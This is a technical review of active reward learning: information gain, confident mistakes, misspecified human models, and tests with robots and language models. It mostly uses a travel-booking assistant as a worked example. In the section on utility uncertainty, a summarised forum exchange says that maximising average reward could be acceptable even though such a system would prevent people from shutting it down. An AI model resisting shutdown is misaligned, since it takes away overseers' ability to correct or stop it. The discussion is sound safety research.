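A success adds 1 to a, and a failure adds 1 to b. Cook proves that a success always lowers the variance if the odds against it were at most 2 to 1, but it can raise the variance if success was much less likely than that. Suppose the assistant's belief about how often the traveller picks B over A has a = 1 and b = 9, so it expects B 10% of the time. One choice of B, which counts as a success, raises the variance from 0.0082 to 0.0124, and one choice of A lowers it to 0.0069. The expected variance after one choice is 0.0074, which is again lower than before the choice.

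In some models, uncertainty cannot grow as answers arrive. As Cook notes, if the belief and the noise in the data both follow bell curves, and the size of the noise is known, an observation reduces the variance by the same amount whatever its value. An assistant that learned from ratings this way would be exactly as confident after a rating of 0 as after a rating of 1, even if it had been almost sure the rating would be 1. Its uncertainty would reflect only the number of ratings, so it could not be used to detect that something was wrong.

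### The trap of a confident mistake

Choosing each question to minimise expected entropy is the same as choosing it to maximise expected information gain. Kulick, Lieck and Toussaint (2015), in *The Advantage of Cross Entropy over Entropy in Iterative Information Gathering*, argue that this criterion can keep a learner stuck in a confident but wrong belief, because the learner must become more uncertain before it can correct that belief.

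In Kulick and colleagues' example, a learner samples points on an unknown curve to find out which of two models produced it. Both models are Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over curves, but one produces curves that bend more sharply. The smoother model is correct, but by chance the first two samples fit the other model better, and the learner gives that model a probability of about 90%. The entropy rule then picks a third point very close to the first two. They explain that a sample supporting the correct model would at first raise the entropy. It would fall below its earlier level only if the probability of the correct model rose above 90%.

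They propose choosing the question with the highest expected cross-entropy between the current belief and the next one:

$$q^* = \arg\max_q\ \mathbb{E}_y\Big[-\sum_R P(R)\,\ln P(R \mid y)\Big]$$

Subtracting the entropy of the current belief, which is the same for every question, turns this into the average of D(prior ‖ posterior). The two rules therefore use the same divergence with its arguments swapped. Palomar and Verdú had already studied the swapped version of mutual information in *Lautum information* (2006). "Lautum" is "mutual" spelled backwards.

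The cross-entropy rule scores a change of belief in either direction as useful. Kulick and colleagues also considered scoring the size of the change in entropy, but a belief that flips from 25/75 to 75/25 would then score zero.

The first test of the rule used artificial data from a Gaussian process that depended on some of three input variables. The learner had 50 queries to work out which of the seven possible combinations of variables was the right one. Over 100 runs, the cross-entropy rule reduced entropy fastest, and the standard rule came second. Entropy is an odd measure to use here, since the argument for the cross-entropy rule is that low entropy can accompany a wrong belief.

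An experiment with a simulated robot was a better test because the researchers also counted correct conclusions. The robot had to find out which joints in three pieces of furniture locked others, such as a key that locks a drawer. It initially assigned a 70% probability to each joint being independent. Over 50 runs, the standard rule identified only the three independent joints, whose independence the starting belief already favored. Random exploration slowly identified others. Only the cross-entropy rule reduced entropy substantially, after a slight rise at the first step.

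On a set of medical scans, where none of the three candidate models was correct, neither rule reduced entropy quickly, while random sampling reliably did. Kulick and colleagues suggest that both rules kept selecting samples that challenged the current belief, which kept it from settling.

### Does the trap catch a reward learner?

Suppose that in the flight example R1 is true, but the assistant is 90% sure of R2. The standard rule is better at correcting this mistake.

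| Question | Expected information gain (nats) | Score with the divergence reversed (nats) | Average evidence for R1 per answer, if R1 is true (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A or B?" | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.434 |
| "B or C?" | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.328 |

The assistant asks "A or B?" under the standard rule and "B or C?" under the cross-entropy rule. It starts with odds of 9 to 1 against R1, so it needs 2.2 nats of evidence to reach even odds. That takes about five average answers to "A or B?" or about seven to "B or C?".

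This is no accident of the numbers. If the learner gives the doubted hypothesis a small probability p, and the two hypotheses predict answers with distributions P_doubted and P_favoured, then approximately

$$I \approx p\,D(P_{\text{doubted}} \,\|\, P_{\text{favoured}}), \qquad I_{\text{reversed}} \approx p\,D(P_{\text{favoured}} \,\|\, P_{\text{doubted}})$$

The divergence in the first formula is the average evidence an answer provides for the doubted hypothesis if that hypothesis is true. The standard rule therefore selects the question that would reveal a mistake in the current belief fastest, while the reversed rule selects the one that would best confirm that belief if it were right.

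The formulas also imply that a question that might change the belief always has a higher expected information gain than one that cannot, so the standard rule alone doesn't fully explain why the robot's belief did not change. In Kulick and colleagues' curve example, each hypothesis covers many possible curves. One sample therefore changes what the next is expected to show, and a greedy rule doesn't account for what several samples could reveal together.

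They also argue that greedy selection has no guarantee, because expected posterior entropy is not submodular. A quantity is submodular if each addition contributes less as the collection grows. If answers depend only on the question and the true reward, as Bıyık and colleagues assume, then the information gained from a set of questions is submodular. A set chosen greedily in advance then provides at least 63% of the information of the best set of the same size, by a standard theorem. But that percentage is also an average over the learner's own beliefs, so it guarantees little for a learner that starts out misled.

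The reversed rule has its own drawback when people answer reliably. If any possible answer would rule out a hypothesis completely, the reversed divergence is infinite, however unlikely that answer is. For a traveller who never makes mistakes, many questions would have infinite scores, and the rule could not rank them. Both rules give a score of zero to questions about known ties, so neither gets stuck in the jail.

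A milder problem remains: every question scores low when the assistant is confident. If it is wrongly 99% sure of R2, the best question scores only about 0.004 nats. With a penalty of 0.01 nats per question, the assistant stops without asking and never discovers its mistake. Reversing the divergence wouldn't help, because those scores also shrink in proportion to p.

The most direct evidence on reward queries comes from robots that start with a belief learned from demonstrations. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, point out that people cannot attend to everything while demonstrating. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from a person nearby. The robot then forms a misleading belief about how much distance from the person matters, and it spends its first questions correcting that belief.

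Their remedy changes the robot's belief but still chooses questions by expected information gain. The robot detects from statistical patterns in the demonstrations which features the person taught poorly, and uses a language model to judge which are irrelevant. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, makes its belief about the poorly taught ones completely flat, and concentrates its belief about the irrelevant ones near zero. Expected information gain then favours questions about the poorly taught features, because the robot is most uncertain about them.

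In two simulated tasks with one or two poorly taught features, the corrected belief led to 13.0% higher reward than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four questions in one setting. Correcting only the irrelevant features helped less, so much of the benefit probably came from discarding misleading evidence. The method can also discard good evidence. When the robot wrongly classified a well-taught feature as poorly taught, it started with a worse reward and needed answers to make up for it.

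### When the model is right

A learner that becomes confident in the wrong reward will eventually correct the mistake if its model is correct and it asks enough varied questions. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) proves that the posterior converges to the true reward as the number of randomly chosen comparisons grows. This holds if the people answering follow the Boltzmann model, each with a known, positive and finite β, and the learner gives the true reward a nonzero prior probability.

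The proof compares the true reward with any other candidate. On average, each answer raises the log-odds of the true reward over the other candidate by the divergence between the two rewards' predicted answers. If this divergence is positive for enough questions, the total grows without limit and outweighs any starting belief.

Entropy can rise temporarily even when the learner converges on the true reward. Suppose R1 is true but an assistant is 90% sure of R2. Its entropy rises over roughly the first five answers to "A or B?" and returns to its original level after about ten, when the assistant is 90% sure of R1. Barnett and colleagues' algorithm stops when entropy drops below a threshold, so a learner that starts out confident in the wrong reward could stop before its belief begins to correct. The learner in their experiment started with a uniform belief, which avoids this problem.

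### When the person does not fit the model

The guarantee about the average answer can fail if the person's real choice rates differ from those the learner predicts. An assistant that is 90% sure of R2 expects the traveller to pick B 16% of the time. If the real rate is above about 25%, the assistant's entropy rises on average. In the earlier example, R2 is true and the careless traveller has a β of 0.5 instead of the assumed 2, so they pick B 38% of the time. One answer then raises the entropy from 0.33 to 0.38 nats on average, and the assistant becomes less sure of the true reward.

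With many answers to the same question, a wrong model leads to misplaced confidence more often than to lasting doubt. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) shows that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses whose predictions are closest to the real data in Kullback–Leibler divergence. For "A or B?", R2 is closer if the traveller picks A more than about 72% of the time; otherwise R1 is. The careless traveller picks A only 62% of the time, so an assistant that asks only this question mistakes the preference for a tie.

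The posterior may also fail to settle. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, found that it can remain spread over several hypotheses, and gave an example in which it does not converge in any sense. A reward learner that chooses its own questions can end up in a similar position quite easily, as the careless traveller shows:

- When the assistant leans towards R2, "A or B?" has the higher expected information gain. The traveller picks B more often than R2 predicts, which pushes the assistant towards R1.
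- When it leans towards R1, "B or C?" has the higher expected information gain. The traveller is indifferent between B and C and picks each half the time, which pushes the assistant towards R2.

The assistant's belief therefore swings back and forth for as long as it keeps asking. It leans towards R2, the true reward, only about 70% of the time. If it asked only "B or C?", it would become certain of R2, because the odds for tied flights are even at every β. The assistant's beliefs thus depend on its questions as well as on the traveller. Economists study this feedback more generally, and *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) reviews the theory for learners whose actions determine what data they see.

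Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, observe that active learners rely on their model both to choose data and to interpret it. For learners that predict a number, they split the prediction error into three parts: the error of the best predictor the model allows, the learner's distance from that predictor, and an interaction between the two. The interaction increases the total error when the first two parts point in the same direction and reduces it when they point in opposite directions. Expected information gain does not account for this interaction, or for whether the questions resemble the cases the learner will face later. Their rule for choosing questions adds a term for each, and it outperformed information gain alone in their experiments with wrong models. They did not test it on reward learning.

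Another approach is to correct the model of the person. Reward learning usually treats β as a single fixed number. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes changing it for individual comparisons so that the learner gives less weight to answers likely to reflect a bias. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train language models on people's preferences.) If the assistant is 90% sure of R2 and the traveller picks B, using a β of 0.5 for that answer raises the entropy to 0.38 nats instead of 0.63. But this helps only if the designer knows which answers to distrust. A lower β would also slow the correction if the assistant's belief were wrong.

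A person's answers can also change because they are finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* models someone who makes Boltzmann choices based on a current estimate of their own reward. The estimate may be wrong at first, but its average error shrinks towards zero as the person makes more choices. Suppose R1 is true, but the traveller has never flown B and answers the first 20 questions as if B were worth nothing. An assistant that assumes fixed tastes would then typically favour R2 by about 700 to 1. Once the traveller has tried B and likes it, the assistant needs about 15 more answers to return to even odds, and its uncertainty grows until then. An assistant that modelled how the traveller learns would give the early answers less weight.

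### Unknowns the learner is not asking about

The assistant could treat β as unknown and learn it along with the reward. β would then be a nuisance parameter, meaning that it affects the data but the learner has no interest in it for its own sake. Sloman and colleagues show that nuisance parameters can make the average answer move a learner away from the truth, even when the formula for the answers is correct. This effect, which they call negative interference, happens when the learner's expectations about the nuisance parameter are far enough from its real value.

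Suppose the assistant starts at even odds between R1 and R2, and gives β a 90% chance of being 2 and a 10% chance of being 0.5. In fact, R2 is true and β is 0.5. The traveller picks A 62% of the time, which is closer to a tie than to the clear preference the assistant expects under R2, so at first the average answer to "A or B?" favours R1. The assistant can recover because R2 with a β of 0.5 fits the answers best in the long run, but it needs about 76 answers before that explanation is as probable as R1.

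Asking "A or C?" would help sooner. A is better than C by 1 under both hypotheses, so the answers reveal nothing about the reward, but they are a good test of how reliable the traveller is. After about 20 of these answers, the assistant would be roughly 90% sure that β is 0.5, and from then on the average answer to "A or B?" would favour R2.

Sloman and colleagues describe this choice as a dilemma. Questions that reveal the most about the target often reveal little about the nuisance parameter, and a learner that ignores the nuisance parameter can be misled further as data accumulate. They prove that, under certain conditions, there is no limit to how misleading the data can be. They suggest scoring questions separately for what they reveal about the nuisance parameter and alternating between learning about it and learning about the target, but they do not specify when to switch.

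To see how common the problem is, they drew 10,000 sets of true values from the learner's prior in each of three artificial problems. In one, a model of a person's choices, the target was a stable preference and the nuisance parameter was the accuracy of the person's perception. The most informative question moved the learner away from the truth, on average, in 25% of these cases. The figure was 42% for a linear model and 58% for a Gaussian process, though calculation errors probably affected the Gaussian process figure more. Since the true values came from the learner's prior, that prior was right about how common each value was, but it described many individual cases poorly, as any prior covering a varied group of people would.

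### New hypotheses

Adding a reward hypothesis midway can also raise entropy about the reward, even without a new answer. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure of R1 and 5% sure of R2, an entropy of 0.20 nats. It then realises that the traveller might not mind flight C so much, so it gives R3 (1, 1, 0.5) a probability of 0.2 and scales the other two down proportionally. Its entropy about the reward more than triples, to 0.66 nats. Its entropy about which flights are optimal falls slightly, from 0.20 to 0.17 nats, because A and B are both optimal under R3 as well as R1.

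The guarantee about average entropy covers only a fixed list of hypotheses, and expected information gain does not account for hypotheses missing from that list. Chari and Pattanaik (2026), in *Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning*, had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, supply the list as learning proceeded. The learner had to identify a hidden rule about the numbers from 0 to 100, such as "multiples of 4", by asking whether particular numbers fit. The language model wrote candidate rules as short programs. Each answer eliminated the rules that contradicted it, and when too few were left, the language model proposed more.

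Chari and Pattanaik compared choosing questions by expected information gain with choosing them at random and with a "positive test strategy" of asking about numbers that fit the current best rule. The table shows how many questions each method needed for some of the rules, with a limit of 50.

| Hidden rule | Expected information gain | Positive tests | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
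| Powers of 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Odd multiples of 3 | 14 | 35 | 21 |
| Multiples of 3 or 7 | 8 | not found | 13 |
| Digits sum to less than 8 | 43 | not found | not found |
| One less than a prime | not found | not found | not found |

Expected information gain did worst on the four simplest rules, including the first two in the table. Its questions eliminated many candidates at once, and the language model then often generated replacements that were invalid or too specific. Chari and Pattanaik call this a support-mismatch trap. On harder rules, questions chosen this way helped because they ruled out plausible but wrong candidates.

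The learner's confidence was relative to the rules on its list at the time, so it could be high even when the rule it favored was wrong. In one run, the hidden rule was "multiples of 4", and the learner began with 83% confidence in it. It asked about 64 and then 32, which both fit the hidden rule, and became 100% confident, to the nearest percent, that the rule was "powers of 2". Two further questions, about 22 and 77, left that confidence unchanged. Then it asked about 36, which is a multiple of 4 but not a power of 2, and the answer ruled out "powers of 2".

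The answers in this experiment were always correct and concerned rules about numbers, so the results may not carry over to noisy answers about rewards. But a reward learner has the same underlying difficulty, because it also can't ask questions to distinguish hypotheses it has not thought of.

### Being uncertain and expecting to learn

In the AI Alignment Forum post *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, michaelcohen (2023) argues that uncertainty about what people want is not enough to make an AI system cautious. This challenges one hope for AI safety, that such a system would act cautiously until it knew more. If an agent expects no future observation to change its beliefs, it maximises the average of the reward functions it considers plausible, weighted by their probabilities, as if it were certain that this average was the true reward.

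Suppose flight A has sold out, and the assistant gives R1 a probability of 0.6 and R4 (1, 0, 1) a probability of 0.4. The entropy of this distribution is 0.67 nats, close to the maximum. On average, B is worth 0.6 and C is worth 0.4. If the traveller is out of reach, the assistant books B, as it would if it knew those values for certain. The assistant is just as uncertain if the traveller can answer "B or C?", but then it has a reason to wait, because the answer raises the expected value of the booking from 0.6 to 0.88.

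michaelcohen therefore suggests replacing uncertainty in such arguments with expected information gain, measured as the expected divergence between the agent's beliefs now and some number of steps later. The post adds that this quantity goes to zero "pretty fast" as the agent acts. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment that the theorem cited says nothing about speed. michaelcohen agreed, but expected the total over all time to be finite. For a finite list of reward hypotheses that must be true on average, because the agent can't expect to gain more information than the entropy it starts with. An assistant at even odds between two rewards has 0.693 nats to gain, so at most 69 questions can each be worth 0.01 nats or more on average.

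Shah accepted that uncertainty makes a difference only while there is something left to learn. He said he still talks about uncertainty because that is what changes in the code, where a distribution over reward functions replaces a single known one. His own doubts about the approach were that it seems hard to create a list of reward functions that is sure to include the true one, and hard to interpret observations correctly as evidence about it. The designer has to choose the rule that links rewards to observations, and no fact about the world determines that choice. If both problems were solved, he thought maximising the average reward would be fine, even though such a system would prevent people from shutting it down.

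michaelcohen replied that the agent would need a good grasp of the true reward by the time it stopped learning, and suggested that this might amount to being able to identify the optimal policy. Shah thought that was too strict, since a household robot doesn't need the perfect cleaning schedule as long as it cleans fairly regularly.

A learner uses the same model to interpret answers and to calculate how much it expects to learn from them, so an error in the model affects both. An assistant that is wrongly 99.9% sure of R2 expects to learn almost nothing from asking and has little reason to wait for an answer. With the careless traveller, the assistant makes the opposite error. Its belief keeps returning to near even odds, where it expects to gain about 0.09 nats from its next question, so it would still expect to learn after thousands of answers that had left it no more certain.

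## What do tests with people and language models show?

Choosing questions carefully sometimes works better than asking at random, but the advantage is less reliable with human labels and language models than in small simulations. We also learn little from these tests about ties between optimal actions, because researchers usually measure how well the learner predicts people's choices or how good its chosen behaviour is. A learner can do well on both measures without finding every optimal action.

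### Robots

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tested active selection on 12 simulated control tasks, such as running, twirling a pen and finding a way through a maze. A neural network had to predict which of two short stretches of movement a person would prefer. Training started with 8 answers and could add up to 60 more, to questions selected from a pool of 150,000. Simulated people answered according to the Boltzmann model and made mistakes 5–15% of the time.

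Expected information gain requires a posterior, which is hard to compute for a large network. Zhou and Biyik's method, PreferenceEKF, tracks uncertainty along only 200 directions in parameter space. To find them, it trains the network briefly on the first answers and picks the directions in which the parameters vary most during training. An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for revising an estimate after each new measurement, then updates a normal distribution over those directions. The learner draws 100 networks from this distribution to estimate each question's information gain.

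The table compares choosing questions by information gain with choosing them at random, for PreferenceEKF and four other ways of representing uncertainty. The score summarises how well the network predicted held-out answers over the 60 questions. Each method had 12 runs per task.

| Method | Gain in score from choosing questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
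| Dropout (switching off random parts of one network) | −0.02 | 0.825 |
| Laplace approximation (a bell curve around one trained network) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Markov chain sampling of the last layer | 0.03 | below 0.001 |

PreferenceEKF did almost as well with random questions as with chosen ones. It predicted answers significantly better than three of the other methods and about as well as Markov chain sampling, and it took 12 minutes instead of 780. In these tests, improving how a method learned from answers often helped more than improving how it chose questions. Answer entropy was the worst of the three acquisition functions overall, and PreferenceEKF did no better with it than with random questions.

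Zhou and Biyik also used existing labels from crowd workers. No method did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suggest this was probably because the workers had different preferences and the methods had trouble representing the mixture.

The measure was log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the actual answer. It penalises a learner that mistakes a tie for a preference. For two tied options, a learner that predicts even odds scores −0.69 on average, while one that gives 88% to one of them scores −1.13. But the test questions were random pairs, so few of them would have compared two of the best movements. Despite the differences in prediction, policies trained on the learned rewards performed about equally well whichever method had learned the rewards.

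Merker and colleagues tested their corrected starting belief with 12 people, using a simulated robot arm that carries coffee. The robot started from either the standard belief or the corrected one, and asked its questions with or without explaining which feature it was unsure about. Each person tried all four combinations and answered ten questions for each of two tasks. The corrected belief and the explanations both significantly increased reward, and they worked especially well together. People found the explained questions easier, but did not significantly prefer them. The robot chose its questions actively in every condition, so the study does not show whether random questions would have worked as well.

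Explanations can also create false ties. A person who focuses on the distance to a laptop may choose at random between two movements that keep the same distance, even if one spills the coffee. In the simulations, explained answers depended only on the features named, so the robot could not learn how to weigh those features against the others. When the demonstrations had taught one feature poorly, results with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined.

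Merker and colleagues scored the robot by the average true reward of the 20 movements it ranked highest, out of 10,000 in the simulations. If 40 movements were tied for best, a robot that recognised only half of them could still get a perfect score.

A robot can also fail to learn because its surroundings offer no informative comparison. Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, addressed this with CRED, a method for delivery robots that invents new maps to ask about. It works in four steps:

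1. Draw many reward hypotheses from the posterior and keep a set that differ widely.
2. Find the best route under each one.
3. Calculate the information gain from comparing each pair of routes.
4. Repeat this on altered maps, for example with gravel instead of grass, and ask about the best pair found on any map.

Tung and colleagues tested CRED with ten simulated users, on grids of 225 squares and on real street maps. One baseline compared randomly generated routes. A second compared routes planned with the average reward, with a random move a quarter of the time. On new grids, CRED's routes earned 0.7% less than the best possible reward, compared with 4.4% for the random-route method, the better baseline. On street maps, the shortfalls were 0.01% and 0.33%, but the difference was not statistically significant. CRED needed about 15 questions, and the random-route method about 25. Neither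 half of CRED beat the random-route method on its own. On the grids, the shortfall was 4.5% when CRED compared the best routes on a fixed map, and 4.8% when it changed the map but used the second baseline's routes.

Tung and colleagues also measured "policy accuracy", the share of states in which the robot took the same action as one particular optimal policy. CRED scored 98% on the grids and the better baseline scored 93%. When several actions are optimal, this measure can count a correct action as a mistake. If R1 (1, 1, 0) is true and the reference policy books flight A, an assistant that books B scores zero even though B earns the same reward. Counting any optimal action as correct would fix this, but it would still not show whether the assistant knew that other actions were also optimal.

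### Why language models face so many near-ties

For a language model, the state is a prompt and the action is a whole response. Most prompts have many good responses. A letter with ten places where either of two phrasings would work equally well has at least 1,024 equally good versions. Requests such as "suggest a name for my cat" also have many good answers that are very different from each other. Exact ties may be rare, because almost any change of wording could matter slightly to someone, but many differences are too small for people to judge reliably.

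People often disagree when they compare responses. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) cites typical agreement rates of 60–75% between labellers. Individuals are not fully consistent either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how language models should use what they remember about a person, ten participants repeated their judgements after three days. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons.

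Agreement rates alone are not enough to determine how many pairs are tied. Suppose two people judge every pair of responses twice and must pick one response each time. The first person picks the better response 80% of the time on every pair. For the second, 64% of the pairs are exact ties, which they answer at random, and they give the same answer both times on the rest. Both people would agree with themselves 68% of the time. Clearer questions or more repetition would help with the first person, but the second has no preference to discover on most pairs.

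Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could also answer "about the same" or say that one response was only slightly better. The "slightly better" judgements were so inconsistent that the researchers used only "much better" pairs to test reward models. This makes the test more reliable, but it doesn't measure whether a reward model can identify near-ties.

### Redundant questions

Early attempts to choose comparisons for language models had little success. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained an ensemble of reward models and used it to choose which comparisons to ask for, but this worked no better than choosing at random. The ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual errors, possibly because all its members started from the same language model and remained too similar.

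Melo and colleagues identified another cause, which was repetition among the questions in a batch. They used about 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts that people had already compared, and let the learner choose which answers to see. Choosing by expected information gain again did no better than random selection on this dataset. The learner chose questions in large batches because retraining after every answer would have been too slow. It scored each question separately, so it could fill a batch with near-copies of the same useful question, and only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct.

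The traveller's return trip shows why this is wasteful. With β at 5, asking which flight is better provides 0.65 nats of information. Scoring two copies of the question separately gives an expected total of 1.30 nats, but the learner has only 0.69 nats of uncertainty to remove. Adding up the scores of similar questions counts the same information more than once. This problem is separate from ties, which information gain handles correctly by giving a known tie a score of zero.

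Melo and colleagues proposed a remedy, BAL-PM, that adds a second term to the score to favor prompts unlike those already chosen. The learner updates this term after each choice within a batch, which requires no new answers and little computing time. To predict people's choices equally well, BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on the Reddit summaries and 68% fewer on news summaries, which it had not trained on. On the Reddit data, the reduction was about the same with language models of 70 billion and 140 billion parameters.

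Their measure was also log-likelihood, but on human answers, so it penalises overconfidence about near-ties. It does not show whether the learner can identify all the good responses to a given prompt. Identifying them would take several comparisons between responses to the same prompt, or a reward model that generalises well from other prompts. BAL-PM favours new prompts, which makes repeated comparisons within one prompt less likely.

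### Active and random selection in 2026

More recent tests have measured the effect on the language model itself, and their results differ. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random selection for training models of up to 7 billion parameters with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The model being trained generated several responses to each prompt, an automatic judge compared some of them, and the model learned from those comparisons.

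Their active rule first selected the prompts on which the model's responses were least predictable, and then the response pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. The first step can favour prompts with many good responses even if the model has already learned people's preferences, because a model that gives all those responses is hard to predict. The second step then favours pairs that are not predicted to be tied.

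Active selection brought no consistent benefit. Oh and colleagues measured the win rate, which is how often a judge preferred the trained model's responses to those of the model it started from. On harmlessness, they tested three models with four judges, and active and random selection each had the higher average win rate in six of the twelve combinations. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection was ahead for all three models, by as much as 85% to 66%. Each round of questions and training also took 181 seconds with active selection, compared with 9 seconds with random selection.

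Active selection helped in some unstable set-ups. With a weak judge, Gemma-2B's accuracy on general tests fell by an average of 12 percentage points under random selection, but by less than half a point under active selection. Such failures may not show up in win rates at all. In one run, Gemma-2B ended up giving only empty responses, yet its win rate according to the judge was above 70%.

Oh and colleagues suggest that random selection did well because the model's own responses already provided plenty of useful comparisons. They tested only one active rule, and they leave open whether the result holds for much larger models.

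In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) obtained large improvements with a wider range of responses. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote responses, and the learner chose two for an automatic judge to compare. The researchers then used the comparisons to fine-tune a model with 8 billion parameters and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting scores of 0.506 for the fine-tuned model and 0.290 for the reward model.

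| How the learner chose the two responses | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling: best response under each of two reward draws | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Reversed version: best under one draw, worst under another | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
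| Always a small model's response and a large model's | +0.137 | +0.100 |

The two methods designed to find large differences in quality produced better fine-tuned models with 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons than random selection did with 60,000. The reward models benefited less and needed about 40,000 comparisons to approach their best scores.

Double Thompson sampling did worse than random selection on both measures. It found good responses but often compared two strong ones, which gave the model little to learn from. Similarly, an assistant that asks whenever two draws disagree about the best flight asks most of its later questions about tied flights.

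Looking for large differences avoids this waste, but may prevent the learner from finding every optimal action. Suppose the travel assistant starts out considering R1 and R2 (1, 0, 0) equally likely and uses the reversed method, breaking ties at random. It would compare A with C in 56% of its comparisons, although doing so gives no information about whether B is optimal.

Much of the benefit for fine-tuning also required no active learning. Always pairing a small model's response with a large model's gave the highest score, and it didn't require a judge. This suggests that clear differences in quality mattered more than the learner's uncertainty. It may also help explain why Oh and colleagues found so little benefit, since their learner chose among responses from a single model, which probably varied less in quality than responses from 30 models.

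### Keeping or dropping tied pairs

Developers can also deal with near-ties after collecting the answers. In summarisation, Chen and colleagues got better results from ordinary DPO by removing tied pairs, even when a model identified the ties without human labels. But the tied pairs also kept the trained model closer to the one it started from. This effect was stronger in translation, where half the pairs were ties, than in summarisation, where one in eight were.

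Tied pairs have this effect because training should not change the relative probability of two equally good responses. If the original model was twice as likely to give one as the other, the ideal trained model would be too. A forced label instead trains the model to treat one response as better. If each pair is used only once, no opposite label corrects this.

Staying close to the original model could therefore help preserve a variety of good responses. But Chen and colleagues measured task performance and distance from the original model, not how many good translations or summaries the trained model could still produce. A model can also stay close to an original that already favoured a few responses. Their results do not show whether training on forced choices, or dropping ties, narrows the range of good responses.

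### What the usual scores leave out

Allowing judges to report ties makes a comparison fairer but does not solve this problem. Oh and colleagues' GPT-5 judges had to name a winner. In *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on a language model, people could answer "Tie", which counted as half a win. Suppose a prompt has 20 equally good responses. One model always gives the same one, and another gives all 20 equally often. Each would have a 50% win rate against the other, whether or not judges could report ties.

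None of these studies measured whether the learner had found the full optimal set. The robot tests also asked too few questions to identify close ties by repeating them. Ruling out a gap of 0.1 would take about 600 answers from the traveller, but Merker and colleagues asked each person ten questions per task, and Zhou and Biyik's learner asked 60. Datasets for language models are much larger, but Melikidze and colleagues collected only one comparison per prompt, so their learner had to rely on what it learned from other prompts.

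A direct test would use prompts for which researchers know all the acceptable answers. It would check whether the learner rates every acceptable answer above every unacceptable one and rates the acceptable ones about equally. RewardBench 2, the benchmark that Melikidze and colleagues used for their reward models, includes questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Their main results give only the overall score, so they do not show which way of choosing comparisons worked best on those questions.
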